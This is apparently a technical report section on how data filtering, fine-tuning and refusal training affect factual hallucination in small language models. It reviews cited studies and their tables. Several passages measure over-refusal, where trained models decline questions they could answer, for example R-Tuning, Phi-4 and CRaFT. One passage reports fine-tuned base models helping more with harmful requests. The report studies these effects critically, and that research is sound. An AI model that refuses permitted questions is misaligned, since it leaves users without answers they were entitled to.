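Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking a university from a list of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer for each, and trained models only on these biographies. A model could get these random facts right only by memorizing them, so they could calculate from its performance the minimum number of bits it had stored.

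The figure of two bits held across many model sizes and data sets, provided that each fact occurred about 1,000 times in training. For a model with 1.08 billion parameters, it gives

1.08 billion × 2 bits = 2.16 billion bits = 270 megabytes

At 2 bits per parameter, the 1.08-billion-parameter model could store about 45 million of the invented biographies, each of which takes 47.6 bits without the name. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. The smaller model has about 15% of that capacity.

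Less favourable conditions reduce the figure considerably. The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's ratios to the same model. The last two rows use the factors by which useless text, or "junk", reduced capacity in their experiments.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 1.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact occurs 1,000 times | 2 | 270 MB |
| Each fact occurs 1,000 times; model then compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | about 95 MB |
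| Each fact occurs 100 times | 1 | 135 MB |
| Each fact occurs 100 times; seven eighths of the text is junk | as little as 0.05 | about 7 MB |
| Each fact occurs 100 times; seven eighths is junk; a marker precedes useful text | about 0.5 | about 68 MB |

Compression to 4 bits matters because developers often use it to fit a model on a phone. Compression to 8 bits lost almost nothing, and a better 4-bit method might lose less than the one Allen-Zhu and Li used. A model trained on real text also uses parameters for grammar, reasoning and much else, so 270 megabytes is probably optimistic for facts alone.

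Some later estimates are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, the 1.08-billion-parameter model would store about 486 megabytes. But that estimate covers memorization of training data, not generalization, so it may not translate directly into facts a user could retrieve.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) trained models of 44 and 69 million parameters on tables of company information and counted how many facts each could learn with over 95% accuracy. More passes through the data raised the number, but with diminishing returns, and past a saturation point the models could not learn more facts even with 3,000 passes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate from the same research that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every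 fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, in 100 passes. A model with a billion parameters would have to leave out nearly all of those facts.

### Which facts to leave out of pretraining

In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, one eighth of the training text described the people whose biographies they wanted the model to learn. The other seven eighths was junk, describing people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so each appeared less than once on average. When each useful fact occurred 100 times, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Training ten times as long, so that each useful fact occurred 1,000 times, recovered most of the loss and left capacity only a factor of 1.3 below its level with 100 occurrences and no junk.

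Junk data that repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people did no harm. The damage came from junk with many facts that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn, and a filter that looks only for spam or bad grammar would miss them.

Developers can also keep such text and mark the useful passages instead. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A developer might similarly put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned during training to prioritize text after the marker, without prior information about which sources were good. Their junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones, whereas junk on the web often looks different from reference text, so a real model may suffer less from junk and gain less from the marker.

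Microsoft deliberately removed some facts from the training data for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that can run on a phone, to save capacity for reasoning. One example was the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, which the developers thought might be worth keeping for a much larger model. They suggested using a search engine to make up for the model's weak factual knowledge. Removing a match result does not stop the model from inventing a score when asked, so this filtering can reduce errors only indirectly, by freeing capacity for other things.

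More recent work prunes training data so that a small model memorizes more facts. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) found that when the training text contains more information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer correct facts than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare.

One plausible reason is that the model stores only parts of facts. The birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset have 67,200 possible values, so each takes about 16 bits. A model that stored 8 bits of every date would narrow each one down to about 260 candidates and get almost none right. With the same space, it could store half of the dates completely and get those right.

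Ye and colleagues select data by its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, to limit the number of facts and even out how often each occurs. On Wikipedia text, this let a model with 110 million parameters memorize 1.3 times as many facts about entities as ordinary training did, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full data. This implies that with ordinary training the larger model memorized only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one, so matching it is a smaller gain than the difference in size suggests.

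Knowing more facts does not by itself make a model guess less. If pruning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B on AA-Omniscience by the same factor, from 12.8% to 16.6%, and left its hallucination rate at 80%, wrong answers would fall from about 70% to 67% of all questions, and the net score would rise from −57 to −50. The model would know more without being better at judging the limits of its knowledge, which is how Yona and colleagues describe most progress on factual questions so far.

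General quality filters are even less directly related to hallucination. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes UltraClean, a filter the MiniCPM team built for models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. To judge a candidate data set with little computation, the team added it to the last steps of training a nearly finished model and measured the gain in performance. They then used the best data to train a classifier that filtered large amounts of web text. The 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Qwen3-8B after training on 22% as much data.

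This is evidence of efficiency, from standard benchmarks and tests of long texts and speed, and it leaves open whether the filter reduced hallucination.

Filters that remove every near-duplicate may leave a model with facts that it can recite but not use. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each biography always consisted of the same sentences in the same order, models memorized the text but could answer almost no questions about it.

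### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Fine-tuning data usually comes from human writers or larger models, so it contains facts that a small model never learned. To study the effect of such facts, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first had to establish what a model knew (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They tested PaLM 2-S, the middle size in a family of Google models, with short questions based on Wikidata.

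For each question they built ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen similar questions and their answers. For each prompt, the model gave one *greedy* answer, choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). They used these 170 answers to sort the question into one of four classes.

| Class | Rule | Share of questions | Example, with the correct answer |
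|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All 10 greedy answers are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one random answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

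The classes are reasonably accurate. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions classed as unknown. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, more of the questions classed as unknown turned out to be answerable.

### What happens when the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of unknown questions. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 *epochs*, or passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy.

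The harm appeared when training continued to 50 epochs and the model learned the unknown examples too. When half the training examples were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The model answered every question, so its rate of wrong answers rose by the same 4.2 percentage points.

A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. On question types absent from the training set, the coefficients were 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U. Learning the locations of obscure places could thus make the model less accurate on questions about who founded a company.

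The next table shows test accuracy after training on a single class of question, with the natural mixture of all four for comparison.

| Training questions | All test questions, at the best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known, after 50 epochs | Maybe known, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
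| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got barely half of the highly known questions right. However, training only on the facts it knew best did not give the best results either. Training on questions that the model sometimes got wrong made it more reliable on similar questions, and a filter that kept only highly known questions would have lowered accuracy on those similar questions by almost ten points.

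The natural mixture did nearly as well as the best set when training stopped at the right moment. A developer with one task and a good validation set may therefore need only early stopping instead of a filter. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping is harder with many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point.

Filtering did not teach the model to recognize what it didn't know. The best model in the table was trained on data that contained no refusals, and it answered 43.6% of the questions correctly. If it attempted all the other questions, as such models do, its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience definition would be 100%. Filtering reduced errors by preserving correct answers, not by improving the model's judgement or making it answer fewer questions.

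### How unfamiliar examples shape guesses

Fine-tuning data also influences how a model responds when it does not know the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model has difficulty learning the right response to each unfamiliar training example. It can still reduce its training loss by learning a "blind guess", the mixture of responses that fits the unfamiliar examples best on average. After fine-tuning, it falls back on that mixture whenever a question is unfamiliar.

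They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, producing one model from each. In the first set, the answers A, B, C and D were equally common. In the second, they were equally common among familiar questions, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's choices approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

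By this account, a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions confidently will also give confident answers to other questions it knows nothing about. Relabelling those examples "I don't know" trains it to give that response to such questions instead. Deleting the examples removes the harmful training but doesn't teach the model a different response, so it presumably keeps whatever habit it had before.

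### From short questions to general instructions

Most fine-tuning sets contain essays, advice and explanations as well as short factual questions. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) presents NOVA, which filters such data by selecting examples that fit the knowledge already in the model. The researchers tested it on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, keeping only 5 to 15% of the examples.

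At each of these proportions, NOVA outperformed quality filters on three benchmarks. According to the paper, this is because a high-quality response can still contain facts unfamiliar to the model, and training on it then encourages hallucination in long answers. A quality filter is therefore a poor substitute for one based on the model's knowledge. NOVA's models also followed instructions well, sometimes better than models trained on data chosen for that purpose.

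### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Filtering doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn new facts, such as a company's product names. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for ways to train a model on unknown facts without causing hallucinations. They use "hallucination" more narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

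In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these reached 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns.

| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
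|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard, unknown facts removed | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard | about 91% |

A model's attention layers move information between positions in the text. Training only those layers let the model learn the format of the task but almost none of the new facts. This gives some of the benefit of a filter without having to find out what the model knows, although removing the unknown facts preserved slightly more knowledge.

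*Self-distillation* is for developers who do want the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy as the teacher. They then trained on all the facts while penalizing differences between the model's output probabilities and the teacher's:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × difference from the teacher

with λ = 1. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2. Methods that instead limit changes to the parameters themselves left accuracy between 78% and 84%.

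The improvement was smaller on ordinary instructions. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with standard training, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A grader preferred the model's responses 52.3% of the time after self-distillation, 50.5% after standard training and 47.2% after attention-only training, so attention-only training slightly reduced response quality and self-distillation did not.

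### Why new facts displace old ones

To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names like "Bergadena", and others had random labels like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random labels, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, even though the model learned all the new facts.

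Names of intermediate similarity caused intermediate losses. If the model had run out of capacity, or had learned a general habit of making up answers, random labels should have done about as much harm as realistic names.

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two representations. If *M* new facts have a mean squared overlap *r* with an old one, the probability of forgetting the old fact rises with

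η√(M × r / d) / m

where η is the learning rate, *d* is the number of dimensions in the representation and *m* is the margin by which the correct answer led before training. Small models usually have fewer dimensions, and probably hold many facts by narrow margins, so the formula suggests that they forget more easily. Kaplan and colleagues intend it to predict which facts are more at risk, not the exact amount of forgetting.

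Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model had known, so this does not refute Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model had never been able to answer. Gekhman and colleagues' result on new types of question is harder to interpret. They took it as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on its knowledge, but the effect was less than half as large as on familiar types, which would also fit interference that weakens as questions become less like those in training.

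*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews research on another possible mechanism, in which a model that learns new facts becomes more likely to give the answers it learned, even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that has just learned many facts about Greece might name Greece too often.

### A filtering procedure

For short factual questions, a developer can adapt Gekhman and colleagues' method as follows.

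1. Take the exact base model that will undergo fine-tuning, and set aside some questions for testing.
2. Write ten prompts for each remaining question, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same type, and collect one greedy answer to each.
3. Compare the answers with the reference, accepting alternative names and spellings.
4. Keep the question if at least one of the ten answers is correct, which makes it highly known or maybe known.
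5. If none is correct, collect 16 random answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.5. Label the question weakly known if any of the 160 is correct, and unknown otherwise.
6. Leave both of these classes out of ordinary fine-tuning, but save the unknown questions for training the model to refuse.
7. During fine-tuning, track accuracy on highly known test questions and stop when it starts to fall.

For example, if the model correctly answers "Punta Gorda" to four of the ten prompts asking for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, and "Belmopan", the national capital, to the other six, the question is classed as maybe known and stays in the training set. If all ten greedy answers were "Belmopan" but five of the 160 random answers were "Punta Gorda", it would be weakly known. If none of the 170 answers were correct, it would be unknown.

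Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to classify their full data set. Most developers need far fewer, because the ten greedy answers are enough to decide which questions to keep. For 10,000 questions, that means 100,000 answers instead of 1.7 million. The random answers are needed only to separate weakly known questions from unknown ones, which a developer has to do before training the model to say "I don't know". Kaplan and colleagues used 20 answers per question, and Kang and colleagues used 12 for their short-answer questions.

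The thresholds can mislead in both directions. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly per attempt would fail all 170 attempts about 18% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A model that guesses a continent at random will be right about once in seven attempts, so ten answers will probably include a correct one. Questions with few plausible answers therefore need a stricter threshold, such as seven correct greedy answers out of ten.

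### How filters fail

The labels are specific to one model. A 1-billion-parameter model may not recall a fact that an 8-billion-parameter model recalls reliably, so a data set filtered for the larger model can still harm the smaller one. Further pretraining changes which facts a model can recall, and compression to 4 bits may too. A developer who plans to ship the compressed version should at least check a sample of the labels on it.

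One way to avoid labelling is to have the model write its own training responses. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study in which training on such responses led to fewer factual errors than training on responses written using retrieved documents, probably because the documents introduced facts that were new to the model.

Even an accurate label records only what the model can produce, and Kaplan and colleagues note that models often contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. The model might therefore be able to answer a question labeled "unknown" after better training or with a different prompt. If the developer replaces the answers to such questions with refusals, the model may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

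Filters also remove rare facts regardless of their value. A filter based on training loss or frequency may treat a warning about an uncommon drug interaction much like an old football score. In pretraining, the developer can protect important sources by exempting them, repeating them in different words or marking them. In fine-tuning, the developer can use self-distillation instead of deletion. In both cases, the test set needs questions about rare facts that matter to the intended users, because a test of common knowledge would not detect their loss.

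Long responses are harder to filter. A biography may contain nine facts that the model has already learned and one that it hasn't, and deleting the whole response discards all ten. Gekhman and colleagues do not solve this problem. One approach is to label individual sentences by risk.

A filter can also delete every example for which the correct output is empty. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes this problem in models that learn from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper often outputs made-up sentences when nobody is speaking. On 42 recordings of an empty room, its large-v3 version produced words for 62% and some output, even if only a full stop, for all of them.

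Developers of smaller or more specialized models train them on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the invented ones. The filtered data contains almost no recordings whose correct transcript is empty, so the models have almost no examples from which to learn to output nothing. This point is inferred from how developers build the data, because Zolkepli's main comparison covers three OpenAI models and two versions fine-tuned for Malay, not models trained this way.

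Adding silent recordings alone causes the opposite problem, which Zolkepli measured directly. One of the Malay models, trained on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 17% of the empty-room recordings. But it recovered only 41% of the phrases people spoke, compared with 70% for the base model. It had become less likely to write anything at all, much like a language model that refuses almost every question.

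Zolkepli added speech recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", alongside the silent recordings. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in these additions, the added speech reduced invented words on real audio without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the empty-room recordings and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. For a language model, the equivalent is to train on questions it can't answer, paired with refusals, together with similar questions it can answer, so that the form of a question doesn't indicate whether to decline.

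## Teaching refusal with supervised examples

Filtering removes examples that train a model to guess, but it doesn't teach the model what to say when it can't answer a question. The most direct way to teach this is to fine-tune the model on questions it gets wrong, with "I don't know" as the target answer. A small model trained this way usually gives far fewer wrong answers, but it also declines questions it used to get right. Most later refinements are attempts to improve this trade-off.

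### The basic procedure

The method goes back to Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. Ask the model a set of questions with known answers.
2. If the model answers correctly, keep the question and its correct answer as a training example.
3. If the model answers wrongly, keep the question and replace the answer with a refusal.
4. Fine-tune the same model on both kinds of example.

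Zhang and colleagues treated this as a variant. Their main version keeps the correct answer in every example and then asks whether the model is sure. The target is "I am sure" for questions the model got right and "I am unsure" for the rest. The software around the model can then hide the unsure answers. But the model still trains on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues later found harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which probably limited the harm.

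They also tested each question only once, so a question that the model gets right half the time receives its label by chance. Sampling each question several times, as in the filtering procedure above, gives more reliable labels.

Zhang and colleagues used *average precision* to test whether the models' confidence had become more informative. They ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy of the top-ranked answers over all possible cut-offs. The score is high when correct answers come first. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (left of each arrow) with R-Tuning (right). ParaRel consists of short factual questions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions.

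| Test | OpenLLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 92.9 → 93.2 | 93.3 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 68.4 → 69.4 | 78.1 → 74.6 | 64.1 → 77.3 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 24.2 → 25.0 | 58.2 → 59.1 | 51.9 → 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 26.1 → 24.8 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter model improved by ten points or more on three of the four tests. The two smaller models gained at most 2.3 points on any test, and each got worse on one. MMLU questions have four options, so the smallest model's score of about 25 is what random guessing would produce. The original method therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones for small models.

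The R-Tuning models declined to answer between 87% and 99% of the questions in three sets that have no valid answers, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%. These results don't show that the R-Tuning models refuse selectively, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on those sets.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by how much ten sampled answers disagreed, so that sorting them required no reference answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average precision on familiar MMLU subjects from 59.1 to 64.7, but lowered it by a point on new ones. It also beat a method that doesn't change the training and instead uses agreement among ten answers at test time as the measure of confidence. That method was a weak competitor, however, scoring only 48.3 on the familiar subjects, compared with 58.2 for ordinary fine-tuning in the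 table.

### How Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline

Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters, slightly above this report's limit for a small model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes its refusal training in unusual detail. Without that training, Phi-4 would almost never respond that it doesn't know. For example, if asked who the 297th highest ranked tennis player was, it would make up a plausible answer.

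The developers started with trivia questions, such as those in TriviaQA, and ran Phi-4 several times on each to estimate how often it answered correctly. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and an unanswerable version of the question with a refusal to match. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become the same question about an unknown Edgar Greenwood. The developers turned this material into training data using the following rules.

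| Question | Supervised example | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 is usually right | Correct answer | |
| Phi-4 is usually wrong | Refusal | |
| Phi-4 is sometimes right | | Correct answer preferred to refusal |
| Phi-4 is sometimes wrong | | Refusal preferred to wrong answer |
| Unanswerable version | Refusal | |

If Phi-4 answers a question correctly only some of the time, that question produces both kinds of preference pair. One kind ranks a correct answer above a refusal, and the other ranks a refusal above a wrong answer. A supervised example has only one target, so it can't represent this full ranking. The pairs should therefore counteract some of the over-refusal that the supervised examples cause.

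Phi-4 declined more SimpleQA questions as this training progressed. Its F1 on the benchmark fell from 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0% at the end, which was below the base model's score. An F1 of 3.0% means the model answered between 1.5% and 3% of all questions correctly. According to the developers, small models like Phi-4 can get 5 to 10% right. Even if Phi-4 started at 5%, it lost at least two fifths of its correct answers.

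The developers consider the final behaviour better despite the lower F1. In their hypothetical example, a model answers 6% of the questions correctly and 94% wrongly before training, and afterwards answers 3% correctly and 3% wrongly and declines the rest. Its F1 would fall slightly, but its net score would rise from −88 to 0. This is a fair criticism of F1, although a test this hard also barely detects over-refusal.

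The training did not fully work, even on questions like those in the training data. When asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but invented name, Phi-4 sometimes still makes up a biography.

### Questions about invented terms

No model knows the answer to an unanswerable question, so a developer who trains on such questions doesn't have to test each model to find out what it knows. Uluoglakci and Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a fine-tuning set called HypoTermInstruct on this principle. It contains 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions, covering 676 invented terms in 20 topics.

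Each question combines a real term with an invented one. For example, one question asks how nanorobotics could help medicine when integrated with "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", which doesn't exist. The desired response explains what nanorobotics can do, then says that the model has no information about the other term. This trains the model to answer the part it can and decline the rest, rather than refuse the whole question.

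Uluoglakci and Temizel fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They ran 100 training configurations twice on each of the four models, for 400 pairs of runs. Every run used 68,856 training examples. In one run of each pair, all the examples came from seven public instruction sets. In the other, 8,961 examples from HypoTermInstruct (13% of the total) replaced some of the general ones. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

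| Measure | Median change from adding HypoTermInstruct |
|---|---|
| Handling of questions about invented terms | +0.19% to +25.91% |
| Factual precision of biographies (FActScore) | +0.39% to +0.86% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.26% to −0.35% |

The benefit for invented terms was much larger in Gemma than in Llama, and the improvement in biographies, where the prompt contains no invented term, was small in all models. The base models also became worse at following instructions and at declining harmful requests. Uluoglakci and Temizel suggest that the models learned to hold back when uncertain and otherwise be as helpful as possible, so they helped with harmful requests because they are usually confident about those topics. The instruction-tuned versions, which had already learned to decline such requests, deteriorated less.

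Some pairs also had large losses that the medians don't show. In the pair with the biggest difference on MMLU, an instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 32% with HypoTermInstruct and 48% without it. A developer who trains one model rather than 400 pairs should check for a loss of that size.

The most favourable biography example is about the singer Liam Payne. The model trained without HypoTermInstruct made 49 factual claims, with a factual precision of under 10%. The model trained with it made 12 claims, with a precision of 83%. It was clearly right to stop at about the point where the other model began to invent an acting career, but its precision was higher because it wrote less.

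Uluoglakci and Temizel trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to look for signs of a deeper change. The classifiers distinguished real terms from invented ones better after fine-tuning. The direction separating real from invented terms was almost perpendicular to the direction separating easy from hard questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02 at most. They conclude that a model can learn humility without losing knowledge.

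The same result could also be a reason for doubt, because if the two directions are unrelated, recognizing an invented term is probably a different skill from recognizing a real question that is too hard. A small model gets far more questions that are too hard for it than questions about invented terms. Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that the two skills are different, since Qwen3 8B was good at spotting defective questions but almost never responded that it couldn't answer a sound one.

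### Why refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which the basic procedure reduced accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions. They attribute over-refusal to conflicts in the training data.

One conflict arises when the basic procedure gives similar questions opposite labels. A model may correctly name the city that has O'Hare International Airport but not the one that has Chicago Rockford International Airport. It is then trained to answer the question about O'Hare and decline the one about Rockford, although its internal representations of them are nearly the same. If the model can't distinguish the two questions, training it to decline one makes it more likely to decline the other. Zhu and colleagues found many such near-duplicates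 with opposite labels in the training data for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Labels also become outdated, because the developer tests the model only once, before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which questions it can answer. When Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already knew well, its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of the MMLU questions that it had previously got wrong more than half the time. Many of those questions would have kept an "I don't know" label for the rest of training. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it scores the model's current answers.

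A third likely cause is that a stock phrase is much easier to learn than a fact, because thousands of refusal examples train the same few words while every correct answer is different. A correct answer can also begin in several ways, such as "Chicago" or "It is in Chicago", which split its probability. The refusal always begins the same way, so it can be the most probable opening even when the model gives more total probability to answering. None of these studies isolates the effect, for instance by comparing one fixed phrase with many different refusals, but it would explain why refusal carries over so readily to questions unlike those in training.

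### Selecting examples by certainty and change

Zhu and colleagues designed a selection method, CRaFT, to remove both conflicts. They sample ten answers to each open-ended question and record how many are correct and how similar the answers are to one another, which they call certainty. They then fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and with the most certainty, and test the copy again. They discard any question that the original model usually got wrong but the copy answers better, because its "I don't know" label would soon be out of date.

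From what remains, they keep the most certain correct answers and replace the least certain wrong answers with refusals. This leaves a gap in certainty between the two groups, so fewer similar questions receive opposite labels. But the model gets little practice at declining questions that it gets wrong in the same way every time, and repeated sampling can't detect these misconceptions either.

To compare models that decline different numbers of questions, Zhu and colleagues use the score

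C − W × (C₀ / W₀)

where C and W are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the same percentages before. The subtracted term is the percentage of correct answers that random refusal would leave at the same error rate, so a score of zero means that the model's choice of which questions to decline added nothing.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after training on TriviaQA questions. The declined column is what remains after subtracting the correct and wrong answers.

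| Test and method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: no training | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 0 |
| TriviaQA: prompt that invites refusal | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% | 12.0 |
| TriviaQA: basic procedure | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA: CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 |
| Natural Questions: no training | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Natural Questions: prompt that invites refusal | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% | 5.0 |
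| Natural Questions: basic procedure | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | −0.1 |
| Natural Questions: CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 0.4 |

On TriviaQA, CRaFT was better than the basic procedure at choosing which questions to decline, but it did not reduce over-refusal. It gave slightly fewer correct answers, and its advantage came from giving fewer wrong ones. The step that removes outdated refusals from the data had a similar effect. Without it, the model answered 49.1% correctly and 18.0% wrongly, for a score of 12.8. The step thus improved the model's choices but also made it decline more, which is not what the explanation of over-refusal predicts.

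On Natural Questions, which the training did not include, both trained models declined more than half the questions and did no better than random refusal. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" worked better. The poor results may reflect lost knowledge as well as poor judgement, because fine-tuning can destroy knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning without any refusals scored −11.7 on this test. Llama 2 7B did somewhat better, scoring 6.5 with CRaFT and 4.7 with the basic procedure.

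CRaFT was more successful on multiple-choice questions. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 34.0 on MMLU, compared with 20.4 for the basic procedure. On a science test it had not trained on, it scored 21.4, compared with 12.2 for the basic procedure.

### Using internal confidence as the label

Even with ten samples, a lucky guess can make an unknown question look known, and a badly formatted answer can do the reverse. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal state to find such cases. Its method, GeoDe, has three steps.

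1. Test the model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and train a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether it will answer correctly.
2. Apply the probe to the remaining training questions, and measure how far each lies from the boundary between predicted right and predicted wrong.
3. Keep the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. Pair those on the "right" side with their correct answers and those on the "wrong" side with "I don't know", then fine-tune.

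The probe was barely better than chance on the questions closest to the boundary. Its predictions improved steadily with distance from the boundary, which supports the idea that the discarded questions had unreliable labels.

An and colleagues score the result by combining two F1 measures, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for declining those it got wrong. A model that always declines scores zero. The table compares the basic procedure (left of each arrow) with GeoDe (right).

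| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.7 → 69.5 | 54.1 → 53.8 | 10.8 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.6 → 76.9 | 54.5 → 60.2 | 18.7 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 → 77.6 | 58.7 → 61.6 | 21.0 → 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4 → 77.1 | 58.7 → 64.0 | 25.4 → 30.7 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and unlike CRaFT's they mostly extend to Natural Questions. The smallest model benefited least. On SimpleQA it declined at least 97% of the questions it would have got wrong, but its F1 for answering was only 6.8, so it answered very few of the questions it could have got right.

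When An and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, it scored 73.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 77.6 when they used a different set. Because both sets were the same size, this is the best evidence that ambiguous labels harm refusal training. Keeping too few examples lowered the score further, to 68.1 when they used only the farthest 6.25%.

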